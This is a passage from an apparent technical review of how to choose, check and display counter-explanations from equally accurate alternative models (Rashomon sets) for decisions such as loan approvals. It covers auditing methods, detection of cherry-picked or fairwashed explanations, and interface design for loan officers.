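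For neural networks trained on the FICO data, ElliCE's recommendations worked on every retrained network for 100% of applicants, compared with 83% for T:Rex, a rival method. The ellipsoid was therefore wide enough to allow for the variation from retraining. But Turbal and colleagues tuned its size to make the recommendations robust, so the result doesn't show that the models at its edge are accurate enough to serve as opponents.

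For networks, the method freezes every layer but the last, as Proto-RSet does, and treats the last layer's inputs as x. The formula could therefore also find the strongest opposing model for a prototype network. Inverting H takes the most computation, and the developer does it once for each reference model.

### Choosing from a list of trees

Trees have no such formula, but a complete list makes the choice simple:

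1. Before looking at the applicant, fix the tolerance, a separate limit on error and a minimum number of borrowers at the leaf.
2. Go through the trees from the lowest loss upwards, and skip any that break these limits or predict the same class as the reference tree.
3. Keep the first tree that remains, which is the lowest-loss opponent.
4. Continue to the end of the list, and group the other opponents that give the applicant the same reason.
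5. If another group's best tree has a loss too close to the first one's to distinguish, choose the tree with fewer features that the user has not seen.

With the ordered list from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, a lender in a hurry can stop at step 3. The list is ordered by error plus a penalty for each leaf, so the first opponent may not be the most accurate. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a two-leaf tree with 30% error scores 0.32, so it ranks ahead of a four-leaf tree with 28.5% error, which scores 0.325.

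Step 4 matters because trees that differ elsewhere may send the applicant down the same path, and because different paths may amount to the same argument. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026), which presents a readable kind of tree ensemble, gives examples of the second problem. In breast-cancer data, two rules shared two conditions on tumour shape and size but differed in their other conditions. The overlap between the patients they selected was 0.987, where 1 means identical groups. In heart-disease data, two rules with different conditions selected exactly the same patients. The lender should therefore compare the past borrowers each path selects, as well as the tests along it.

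The case for the chosen tree's prediction consists of the applicant's path through the tree and the repayment record of past borrowers who followed the same path. For the applications tree, the lender would write, "Of 400 past borrowers with no late payments in two years and at most three recent applications, 280 repaid." The officer needs the same information about the reference tree's leaf, because otherwise she would have evidence for only one of the two predictions.

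### More than two classes

When there are more than two classes, the opposing model could predict any class other than the classifier's. Donnelly and colleagues note that the earlier methods for finding Rashomon sets of trees, additive models and risk scores were all for two-class problems. However, Xin and colleagues say that TreeFARMS can be generalised to more classes, and SORTD already accepts any set of labels. One pass through the list can record the lowest-loss tree that predicts each alternative class.

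The class that a near-equivalent model can reach most easily need not be the reference model's runner-up. In a linear model with a set of weights for each class, let mₖ be the reference class's lead over class k. Let vₖ measure how easily near-equivalent models can change that lead, as xᵀH⁻¹x did for two classes. Class k can catch up at a tolerance of

εₖ = mₖ² / (2vₖ)

Suppose a model identifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow. The clay-coloured sparrow's score is 0.6 higher than the chipping sparrow's, with v = 12, and 0.8 higher than the Brewer's sparrow's, with v = 40. The chipping sparrow is the runner-up, but it needs a tolerance of 0.36/24 = 0.015 to tie with the clay-coloured sparrow. The Brewer's sparrow needs only 0.64/80 = 0.008, because the data constrain the weights that separate it from the clay-coloured sparrow less tightly.

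The lowest of these tolerances is exact within the quadratic approximation, because a third class that scored above both classes at that point would have matched the reference class at a lower tolerance. For the other classes, the formula gives only a lower bound, since a model that raises class k above the reference class may raise another class higher still. To find the exact tolerance, the developer has to require class k to beat every alternative, which makes the optimisation problem slightly larger.

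The alternative that requires the smallest loss of accuracy is a sensible default, but a doctor may prefer the most dangerous one. If a model that predicts melanoma is within the tolerance, the case for melanoma could be more useful than the case for a second harmless condition, even if the harmless condition requires a smaller loss.

### Training a model to disagree

Reingold and colleagues instead train a new model to contradict the reference model, either across the whole dataset or on one chosen case. This works when nobody can list the models or describe them with an ellipsoid.

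Across the dataset, they tried two changes to the training loss. One adds a penalty for agreeing with the reference model f:

average loss of g on the true labels + λ · average loss of g on the opposite of f's predictions

When f is wrong, both terms push the new model g towards the right answer, but when f is right, they conflict. At λ = 1 the conflicting terms cancel out, so training favours neither class. This probably explains why training became unstable when λ was 1 or more. The other method gives the cases that f gets wrong a weight of 1 + λ.

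They tested both on the hotel reviews, with a reference model that was 88% accurate and made 38 mistakes on 320 test reviews. These figures imply how often the new model was right when the two disagreed, shown in the last column:

| Method | λ | Accuracy of new model | Disagreement | Reference mistakes corrected | New model right when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | 0 | 88.9% | 8.7% | 40.1% | 55% |
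| Penalty | 0.5 | 80.7% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 26% |
| Extra weight | 0 | 85.9% | 8.7% | 28.4% | 39% |
| Extra weight | 50 | 82.6% | 14.9% | 40.1% | 32% |

The two rows with λ = 0 differ because the methods used different batch sizes. In both methods, most of the extra disagreement came from new mistakes. The penalty method nearly doubled the number of disputed reviews, but the share of them that the new model got right fell from more than half to a quarter. An opponent about seven points less accurate than the reference model would also fall outside any strict Rashomon set.

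The penalty worked better on census data, where the task was to predict income. Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 increased disagreement from 6.1% to 10.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. The share of the reference model's mistakes that the new model corrected also rose, from 13.5% to 22.7%. The amount of useful disagreement therefore depends on the data, and a developer has to measure it.

To contradict the reference model on one case, Reingold and colleagues add that case to the training data with the opposite label. One review among 1,280 has little influence, so they also tried smaller training sets:

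| Training reviews | Predictions reversed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,280 | 54% | 88.0% |
| 640 | 72% | 88.9% |
| 320 | 91% | 84.4% |
| 80 | 100% | 67.5% |

Training on half the data gave the best result for counter-explanations because it produced an opposing model for almost three-quarters of reviews with no loss of accuracy. On the income data, the method reversed 98.7% of predictions even with the full training set. However, the method can miss an opposing model that exists, whereas the integer program of Marx and colleagues can prove that none exists.

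For a neural network, they instead continued training on the disputed review alone until the prediction changed. This took no more than about 20 steps for roughly 80% of reviews, and the resulting networks remained about 88% accurate. But when the change took fewer than five steps, the old and new explanations shared about 95% of their most important words. A reversed prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a different argument, because the network may have changed just enough to cross the threshold. The developer should compare the two explanations before presenting them as a dispute.

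The search for a single case is for a model that gives a particular answer, so it shows only the smallest loss of accuracy needed to get that answer.

### Organising the conflicting models

A lender with many near-equivalent models can show how they relate before choosing one by using computational argumentation, which represents conflicting information as a network of arguments. In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) treat each model and the counterfactual it generates for the applicant as arguments that support each other. Two models that disagree attack each other, except that a model cannot attack one that the user prefers to it, for example because the other is more accurate. A model also conflicts with another model's counterfactual if that counterfactual would not change the first model's prediction.

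The method then looks for groups of arguments that have no internal conflict and can counter every attack from outside, and returns the largest group. In one example, three models refuse a loan and two approve it. A majority vote would refuse the loan, but the method approves it because the two approving models don't conflict, while the three refusing models give incompatible advice. A change that reverses one model's refusal may not reverse another's.

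The example has two acceptable groups, one containing the two approving models and the other a single refusing model, each with its counterfactuals. A lender could take the explanation from the selected group and the counter-explanation from the other. Jiang and colleagues' method returns only one group, and they leave reporting several to future work. Their groups also depend on whether the models' counterfactuals are compatible, so two models in the same group may still have different reasons for their predictions.

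*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) measures how widely a counterfactual holds across models. In its example, three models reject a loan applicant. Asking for less than £10,000 would change one model's decision, while repaying over more than ten years would change all three. A lender could likewise count how many near-equivalent models rely on a fact such as the clean payment record, to see whether the chosen opposing model's main reason is common or unusual.

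*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general structure for evaluative AI, which is decision support that gives evidence for and against each option and need not recommend one. Every option, piece of evidence, and link of support or attack starts with a weight between 0 and 1. A formula then updates the strength of each option and piece of evidence based on the strengths of the items linked to it, and the options' final strengths determine their ranking.

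Their medical illustration links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. If every item starts with a weight of 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both reach a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator reaches 0.31. A doctor who doubts a test result can lower its weight and see whether the ranking changes. The loan officer could do the same with the payment record. Each tree's path could supply evidence for the class it predicts.

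Yin and colleagues set out principles for such a ranking. For example, more supporting evidence should never lower an option's rank, and if two options have the same evidence against them but one has all of the other's support and more, that one should rank at least as high. Several existing formulas satisfy these two principles, but it is still unclear whether the ranking stays stable when the weights change slightly.

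These principles could produce misleading rankings with a Rashomon set. If a lender counted a thousand trees as separate pieces of evidence when they all rely on the same clean payment record, repayment could rise in the ranking without any added information. To avoid this, the lender would have to merge the trees first. The proposal is also a position paper with no experiments. Yin and colleagues do not intend the ranking as a final decision, but it could work as a recommendation in practice.

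### Combining the parts

No published interpretable classifier appears to build a Rashomon set, select the strongest opposing model for a case and present both models' reasons. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* comes closest because it compares alternative rules from readable models, but its alternatives support the same class. A developer has to combine methods from separate works, which measure loss differently. For example, a 5% tolerance on a tree's penalised error can't be converted directly into the extra logistic loss of 0.02 allowed in the linear example. This is another reason to apply one limit on held-out error to opposing models from different model classes.

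## Checking a counter-explanation before showing it

If the lender chooses the applications tree as the opponent for the applicant it refused, the loan officer will see explanations from two equally accurate trees and may conclude that their predictions are equally likely to be right. That conclusion can be badly wrong when the lender has searched for the opponent. A counter-explanation can also misdescribe the model behind it, or come from an opponent that the lender picked to serve its own interests.

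### How often the opponent is right

The officer's conclusion is roughly correct for a fixed pair of models and two classes. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 held-out borrowers, and the reference model is one percentage point more accurate over the 1,000. That is a difference of ten borrowers, so the reference model must be right on 55 of the 100 and the opponent on 45. If they were equally accurate, each would be right on 50.

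This no longer holds when the lender looks for a new opponent for each applicant. Suppose the reference model is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 borrowers, and the lender has four opponents that are as accurate as it is. All four correct the same 80 of the reference model's mistakes, but each makes 80 new mistakes on a different set of borrowers, with no overlap between the sets.

| | Opponent right | Opponent wrong |
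| --- | --- | --- |
| Each opponent alone | 80 | 80 |
| At least one of the four disagrees | 80 | 320 |

The lender can now find an opponent for 400 borrowers, but the reference model is right about 320 of them. The counter-explanation therefore supports the wrong answer for 80% of these borrowers, even though each opponent is right in half of the cases where it disagrees with the reference model.

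With two classes, a counter-explanation can be right only where the reference model is wrong. The share of counter-explanations that are right therefore can't exceed the reference model's error rate divided by the ambiguity (the share of cases with an opponent). If the reference model is wrong on 5% of cases and 40% have an opponent, at most one counter-explanation in eight is right. A larger tolerance lowers this limit, because more cases have an opponent while the reference model's errors stay the same.

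The lender can find the actual rate by running its whole selection procedure on held-out borrowers and counting how often the chosen opponent was right. If it was right in 80 of 400 cases, the rate is 20%, with a standard error of two percentage points. The officer needs this figure as well as the accuracy of the two trees.

### How much of the set opposes the prediction

In the example, all four opponents disagree with the reference model on each of its 80 corrected mistakes, but only one disagrees on each of the 320 correct predictions. Real data will rarely separate this neatly, but the share of models that oppose a prediction is still more informative than whether any model opposes it.

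*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes a measure for individual cases called the conflict ratio. If n₁ models in the Rashomon set R predict one class for case x and n₀ predict the other, the ratio is

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / |R|

The share of models in the minority runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 60 of 200 models predict that the applicant will repay, this share is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if 140 of them predict repayment, although the lender's refusal is then the minority view. For a counter-explanation, the lender should therefore report the share of models that disagree with its own prediction.

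As with ambiguity, retraining estimates the ratio better when the training data vary. But the paper's test on US employment data used a tolerance of ten percentage points, and the best tree was 77.6% accurate, so some of the conflict may have come from much weaker trees.

The ratio also depends on how the developer builds the set of near-equivalent models. Compared with complete lists of these models, sets built by retraining produced too many highly contested cases in two datasets and too few in a third.

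The paper recommends human oversight for cases with high ratios. But the ratio measures disagreement and leaves open which side is right, so the lender has to compare it with past outcomes. Suppose the 400 contested borrowers from a larger set of models divide as follows:

| Share of models opposing the prediction | Borrowers | Reference model right | Opponent right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 250 | 225 | 10% |
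| 10% to 30% | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Over 30% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

If the lender showed counter-explanations only in the last group, they would be right half the time, but only 50 borrowers would receive one.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* uses the models' probabilities as well as their predicted classes. For M models f₁ to f_M with an average probability f̄(x), its score is

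|f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|

The first term, the ensemble margin, is the distance between the models' average probability and the 50% threshold. The second is the average change in the models' probabilities when small random changes turn the case x into a nearby case v. If three models put the applicant's risk at 70%, 65% and 45%, the average is 60% and the margin is 0.10. If small changes move the estimates by four percentage points on average, the score is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The system sends cases with low scores to an expert.

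In one test, language models that differed only in their random seeds judged whether pairs of sentences had the same meaning. With a single model, the system failed to send about 40% of wrong predictions for review. This fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with 100, with most of the gain coming by the tenth model. But the rule for setting the threshold allows the share of reviewed cases to exceed the models' error rate, which was about 17% here, by 15 percentage points, so experts might have to review almost a third of the pairs. The framework also assumes that the experts always answer correctly.

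Neither measure distinguishes models that all estimate the risk at near 50% from models where some estimate 20% and others 80%, so the lender should check the spread of estimates separately.

Making small changes to a case can also show how fragile a tree's prediction is. The cut-offs tree from the lender example predicts repayment if the applicant uses less than 90% of her credit limit. She uses 85%, so one large purchase could reverse the prediction. The applications tree allows three recent credit applications and she has made one, so its prediction is less fragile.

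### Disagreements that held-out cases can settle

The roughly even split between two models can hide a clear winner for a particular kind of applicant. Suppose the lender's tree and the applications tree disagree about 100 held-out borrowers:

| Lender's tree | Applications tree | Borrowers | Lender's tree right | Applications tree right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| default | repay | 60 | 48 | 12 |
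| repay | default | 40 | 7 | 33 |

Overall, the lender's tree was right about 55 borrowers and the applications tree about 45. But the refused applicant belongs in the first row, where the applications tree was right only 20% of the time. That row has 60 borrowers, so the 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 12% to 32%, and the evidence clearly favors the lender's tree. The second row suggests the lender should be more worried about some of the loans it approves.

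Haghighat and colleagues' method, pairwise reconciliation, corrects whichever model does worse in one kind of dispute, such as the first row. It shifts that model's probabilities by

z = λ(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)(m̄ − f̄)

where f̄ is the model's average probability on the disputed cases, ȳ is the share of them with the predicted outcome, m̄ is the average probability from the whole set of models, and λ balances the outcomes against the other models. Suppose a model gives disputed borrowers an average risk of 60%, but only 35% defaulted, and the whole set's average was 45%. With λ at 0.5, the shift is −20 points, so the model's average falls to 40%. The method keeps a correction only if it reduces the model's squared error on the disputed cases by a minimum amount. It then applies the same shift to new cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction.

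Haghighat and colleagues tested this on 25 models for each of four datasets, covering income, rearrest, moving house and travel time. They counted two models as disagreeing if their probabilities differed by more than five points. Reconciliation reduced disagreement by 91% to 99.8%, and accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging the original models. But the average gap between the predictions and the outcomes of similar held-out cases shrank by only 1% to 5%, so models can agree and still share the same mistakes.

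They also tried local patching, which corrects each model separately if its errors on similar held-out cases mostly point in the same direction. On its own, it reduced disagreement by 19% to 40% but also made the predictions slightly less accurate, perhaps because it used only five neighbours. A third method, outlier correction, changes the recorded outcome of cases that the models confidently get wrong. This is risky for a lender that wants counter-explanations, because if a borrower defaulted when nearly every model predicted repayment, the record may be wrong, or it may be rare evidence for the opposing view.

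Reconciliation is more useful to the lender as a test than as a correction. Part of each shift moves a model towards the average of the set, so some of the resulting agreement doesn't come from outcomes. The shift also depends on another model's prediction, so a corrected tree's path no longer fully explains its output. If the opponent is usually wrong on held-out cases with this kind of dispute, the lender should drop it and look for another. If the reference model is usually wrong on them, the lender should fix it before using it for more decisions.

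### When the opponent needs a post hoc explanation

If the opponent is a neural network, the officer has to rely on a post hoc explanation, which may name reasons the network did not use.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* checks such accounts by changing one feature at a time and observing the prediction. For example, if two explanations name different features as most important, each model should be more sensitive than the other to the feature its own explanation names. The experiments used models that predict house prices and wine ratings, with 50 test cases for each. They compared LIME with SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values. Some of the failure rates were high:

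| Expected behavior | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The top feature affects the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Different top features reflect different sensitivities | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| The top two features' effects match their relative importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The second row is the most worrying for counter-explanations. When two explanations had different top features, the models usually didn't differ in the way the explanations implied. The top features differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP and at most 3% with LIME. For wine, LIME gave all 27 models the same top feature in nearly every case. That feature may really have been dominant, or LIME may have missed differences between the models. An officer could therefore see a false dispute over reasons or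 miss a real one.

These tests covered numerical predictions, and the models did not have to oppose each other. But the lender can run the same check on a classifier. If, according to the counter-explanation, the opposing network relied on the clean payment record, adding a late payment should noticeably raise the network's predicted risk.

Changing one feature can create an unrealistic applicant, such as someone with no loans and a missed loan payment. AXE, a test from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), avoids this by using only real cases. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the cases most similar on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for these cases match its prediction for the original case.

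Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested AXE on models built to produce misleading explanations. The models based their predictions for real people on race or gender, but behaved differently on the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanations attributed the predictions to a harmless feature. AXE gave the true explanation a better score than the false one in all ten settings. In one test on credit data, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68. Of two older measures that change the features artificially, one failed in three of the ten settings and the other in seven.

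AXE gives high scores to features that predict the model's output, even if the model doesn't use them. In Rudin's rearrest example, race might score well because it correlates with the features the model uses. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, though a low score is still a good reason to reject it.

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world. In their simulations with known relationships, explanations were more reliable when equally accurate models produced similar ones. Agreement between the models' predictions was a weaker sign of reliability. Their check applies to a whole dataset, but a lender could adapt it to one applicant.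 If 60 models predict repayment and 50 of them rely on the payment record, that reason is less likely to be a quirk of one model than if each model relied on something different.

Where a readable opponent of similar accuracy exists, the lender should use it and avoid most of these tests.

### The provider's choice of opponent

The lender also has an interest in how its decisions look. It could choose an opposing model whose counter-explanation is weak, so that a refusal seems well founded, or one that draws attention away from an embarrassing feature of its own model.

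In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe how a company can exploit disagreement between post hoc explanations. It can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it gets a convenient explanation, and each explanation it shows could still be technically correct. They show the output of ten counterfactual methods for one refused credit applicant. By choosing among these methods, the company could include any feature in the explanation. It might do this to hide discrimination, avoid blame, promote a belief or increase profit. For example, it could give unwanted applicants advice that is impossible to follow.

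Goethals and colleagues saw no such problem with transparent models at the time, though they suggested further research. Counter-explanations create this problem because the lender can choose among many models, even if each has only one path for the applicant. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies a similar choice among simple models that imitate a complex one. If an accurate imitation looks much fairer than the original, a company can present it as its explanation. The paper therefore measures the risk by finding the least unfair model in the Rashomon set. An auditor could likewise compare the opponent a lender showed with the strongest one available.

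Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the rule that is supposed to select it. Their definition covers a choice among models as well as methods. But a company can choose the explanation first and then announce a rule that favors it. The lender could do this with any of its four opposing trees, because each is the best by some standard.

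Auditors may struggle to notice manipulated explanations. In one of Hinns and colleagues' examples, a company claims to show the counterfactual that changes the fewest features but secretly avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status. Checking the first ten cases revealed no violations, and checking the first 100 revealed only eight. They also compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that banned changes to sensitive features and one that didn't. In 25 pairs, the explanations under the ban changed fewer features on average, so they looked better by that measure.

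Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules fixed beforehand more than detection afterwards. They recommend publishing the full procedure, including random seeds and limits on computation, and agreeing on standards for each industry. Goethals and colleagues also call for independent audits and a say for the people affected. Rerunning a published procedure can show that it could have produced the explanation, but not that the company tried nothing else.

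A complete list of trees makes an audit much easier. Given the data, the settings and a fixed rule, an auditor can recompute the list and check whether the lender showed the first eligible opponent. The lender could still manipulate the result earlier, for example by choosing a reference model with few opponents or a tolerance so small that none qualify. The lender should record these choices before it sees the applicants, and report how often it found no opponent or withheld one.

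### When to show, withhold or abstain

The lender should set its numerical limits using past cases and apply them to every applicant. When the system abstains, the officer gets no recommendation and decides from the file.

| What the checks find | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The opponent exceeds the error limit, or a trivial change to the applicant's data reverses its prediction | Try the next opponent under the published rule |
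| Held-out outcomes clearly favor the reference model in this kind of dispute | Withhold the counter-explanation |
| Held-out outcomes clearly favor the opponent | Abstain, and correct the reference model |
| All the models' estimates are close to the threshold | Withhold the counter-explanation and show the probability |
| A post hoc explanation of the opponent fails its tests | Withhold it and look for a readable opponent |
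| The models' estimates differ widely, past outcomes favor neither side, and the opponent's reasons pass the checks | Show the counter-explanation, with the share of models opposing the prediction and the opponent's past success rate |
| The models' estimates differ widely and past outcomes favor neither side, but no opponent's reasons pass the checks | Abstain |

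## Designing how a counter-explanation is shown

Once a counter-explanation passes these checks, the lender has to decide what the loan officer will see. Reingold and colleagues appear to have run the only experiment in which people made decisions with an opposing model's explanation in front of them, and they tested one layout. Participants saw a hotel review with the words that supported the reference model's prediction highlighted, in orange for real or blue for fake. They then saw a line that began "Another model predicts that this review is", followed by the second model's prediction and its own highlighted words.

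In comments afterwards, many participants wrote that they distrusted the suggestions, and a few said they had followed whichever paragraph had more highlighting. The amount of highlighting is a poor guide to how strong the case is. LIME picked out 15 words for each model, and the display highlighted only those that supported the prediction, so the amount of highlighting depended on how many of the 15 did.

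For most of the choices below, the evidence comes from related displays, or there is only an argument.

### One opponent, several or the whole set

Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, argue that an interface should run several equally good models at once and show the user what each one predicts and why. They call this framework "many simultaneous expert advisors". They reason that people who see only one model have little to compare it with, so they easily trust it too much or too little.

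Luyten and colleagues also judged how much using several models would affect each of 18 published guidelines for human-AI interaction. Seven would stay the same. Five would change a great deal, partly because the system would respond more slowly and partly because the developer would have to revalidate every model after an update. They warn that conflicting outputs could confuse users and erode their trust, especially in medicine and sentencing. They have not tested the framework with users.

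For a yes-or-no decision about one applicant, a second counter-explanation adds less than the first. It supports the same answer, so it can add only another reason. Showing three explanations for "repay" next to one for "default" would also make repayment look like the majority prediction, even if nine in ten near-equivalent models predict default. Showing one counter-explanation is the safer standard choice, and a lender that shows more should show as many explanations for its own prediction.

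An experiment on counterfactual explanations suggests that showing several alternatives need not overwhelm people. In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) built an interface for a loan application and tested it in a laboratory with 112 participants. Some participants saw one example of changes that would reverse the decision, and others saw several. The researchers also tested features meant to help people compare the examples. Participants who saw several examples scored higher on an objective test of understanding and were more satisfied with the explanation. Support for the comparison features came mainly from participants' open-ended answers. The study did not test counter-explanations. Its examples all came from one model and did not dispute the prediction, so they were easier to reconcile than explanations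 from two models that disagree.

At the other extreme, the lender could let people browse the whole Rashomon set. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for the trees that TreeFARMS lists. The tool draws the set as concentric rings. The innermost ring has one sector for each test that can begin a decision path, and a sector's size shows how many trees can be reached through it. Clicking a sector narrows the display to those trees, and following a path to its outer end brings up the tree. Users can also filter the trees by accuracy, height, size of the smallest leaf and the features they use.

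The evaluation consists of two hypothetical scenarios with real data. In one, a data scientist loads 1,365 near-equivalent trees for COMPAS and finds that more than half start with prior crimes. Searches show that no tree ignores prior crimes and that 33 use neither age nor sex. In the other, a developer at an insurance company finds that all 911 trees for a car dataset start with either passenger capacity or a safety score. The scenarios show what the tool can do, but nobody has reported whether real users could use it this way.

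A lender could use a search like the first to check whether any tree that ignores credit use approves the applicant. TimberTrek's filters cover properties of the trees but not their predictions for one person, so the lender would have to add a filter for those predictions. The prototype also handles only two-class trees with few features and levels.

Other tools are scarce. *VAR* (2025) mentions only a handful, including GAM Changer, an interactive interface for additive models. Biecek and Samek plot several good models on one chart, with a curve for each showing how its average prediction changes with one feature. Rudin and colleagues think that showing Rashomon sets to users addresses arguably the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning, how to bring people into the process. The users they have in mind troubleshoot models and add constraints. A loan officer deciding one application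 would probably do better with an opposing model that a developer has already chosen.

Software could also choose a model to suit each user. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) did this for additive models with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries out options and learns which work best for which people. In the online experiment, 108 users received either personalized or non-personalized models. Personalization produced different configurations for different people, but both groups reported understanding their models well, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that personalization makes models easier to understand. It also didn't test counter-explanations, since nobody had to weigh one model against another. Personalizing counter-explanations is risky because an algorithm that learns what an officer likes may learn to show her opposing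 models she finds easy to dismiss.

### Always, on request or only for contested cases

For some applicants, no near-equivalent model contradicts the prediction, so the practical choice is between showing a counter-explanation whenever one passes the checks and waiting for the officer to ask.

Showing the second explanation only on request saves time, but the officers who most need it may be the least likely to ask. In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) point out that people who use AI tools at work have limited time and often put the decision ahead of checking the AI. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer helped them decide correctly when the AI was wrong, but got the lowest user ratings. If a lender leaves the choice to its officers, many will probably skip the second explanation.

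A layered display is a reasonable compromise. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people label political news with a language model's help, recommends a one-sentence summary that users can expand to three points and then to the full reasoning. It also recommends flagging ambiguous cases automatically. The lender's main screen could show a line such as "An equally accurate model predicts repayment because of her payment record", with the details one click away.

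If counter-explanations appear only for contested cases, officers may take a screen without one as a sign that the prediction is safe, which could be a mistake. In the earlier example with four opponents, the reference model was wrong about 80 of the 400 borrowers who had an opponent and about 120 of the 600 who had none, an error rate of 20% in both groups. The lender should measure both error rates on held-out borrowers and tell officers the results. It should also tell them whether a missing counter-explanation means that the lender found no opponent or withheld one.

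### Before or after the officer's own judgement

In an annotation study, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues measured how much an explanation can sway people who have already decided. They asked 124 people to each classify three short news items as left, center or right and rate their confidence. Participants then saw a label from a 2024 version of GPT-4, with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and classified the item again.

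| | One-sentence explanation | Three-point explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their answer | 14 of 186 (8%) | 37 of 186 (20%) |
| Adopted the AI's label after first disagreeing with it | 10 of 68 (15%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |

Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, and by about the same amount whether or not the AI's label matched the one assigned to the publisher. When it didn't match, participants' agreement with the publisher's label fell from 26% to 18%. Those labels are a convention, so the drop doesn't show that people followed the AI into error. The two explanations came from separate runs of the model, and the runs gave different labels to eight of the 60 articles. The difference in switching remained when the researchers left those articles out.

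Most answers stayed the same, but the study can't show that judging first protects people, because no group saw the AI's answer first. A stronger reason to ask the officer to judge first is that, once she has recorded a provisional decision, the system can show her the strongest case against it, whatever the reference model predicts. This is closer to what worked for the trainee anaesthetists in Rudolph's study. An officer who already leans towards approval gains little from a second model that agrees with her, and may only become more confident.

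An officer has to take the time to read the whole file before she gets any help, which makes sense for a mortgage but probably not for a small overdraft.

### Side by side or differences only

A side-by-side display gives each model's case in full. TimberTrek already has a version of this for developers, who can open several trees in separate windows and switch to a view in which the width of each branch shows the share of training cases that reach it. An officer needs only the applicant's path through each tree. Suppose that past disputes of this kind have divided almost evenly between the two models. Her screen could then look like this:

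| | Model in use | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | default | repay |
| Reasons | uses 85% of her credit limit (above 60%); eight-year credit history (under ten years) | no late payments in two years; one credit application in six months (at most three) |
| Past borrowers who followed the same path | 60 of 100 defaulted | 280 of 400 repaid |
| Right in past disputes of this kind | 31 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

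Both sides have two reasons and the same kinds of evidence. This balance matters because participants followed the extra highlighting, and the three-point explanations had more influence. If one tree's path has five tests and the other's has two, the lender can't shorten the longer path without misdescribing it, but it can give both the same space and put the past record where the officer will see it first.

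A display of differences is shorter and works well for two linear models with the same features, where one sentence may cover most of the difference: "The models differ mainly in how much weight they give a clean payment record." It also suits concept models that differ on a visible detail, such as a bird's wing bars. But it is no shorter for the two trees above, since they have no tests in common.

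Leaving out what the models share can also hide a mistake. If both trees use a late payment that belongs to another customer with the same name, the payment won't appear among the differences, and the officer loses a chance to notice the error. The lender could show the differences first and the full paths below them.

### A second model or the system's own doubts

The lender could introduce the opposing case with "Another model predicts repayment" or with "There are also reasons to expect repayment". Reingold and colleagues compared similar presentations, and people followed fewer wrong predictions when they saw a second model's explanation than when they saw one model's evidence for each answer. But the two groups saw different highlighted words as well as different labels, so either difference could explain the result. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that shows identical evidence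 under both labels, which would separate the two effects.

Attributing the reasons to "another model" is more accurate than presenting them as the first model's doubts, because the first model's tree contains no such reasons. But "another model" can also mislead, since it suggests an independent second opinion, like a second doctor's. A fuller label would be "a second model, fitted to the same past borrowers and about as accurate overall".

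This label may reduce trust in the system. Participants who saw the opposing model reported significantly less trust in the AI's suggestions than the other groups did. That drop was probably beneficial in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the reference model was right only 12 times out of 20. For a model that is usually right, the same drop could do harm.

### With or without the share of models that agree

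An officer who sees two opposing models will assume that the near-equivalent models are evenly split. Showing the share of models on each side corrects this. *Cross-model Fairness* (2022) compares a set of models to a jury in which an overwhelming majority may favor the less desirable decision. Most people would treat a single dissenting juror differently from an evenly split jury.

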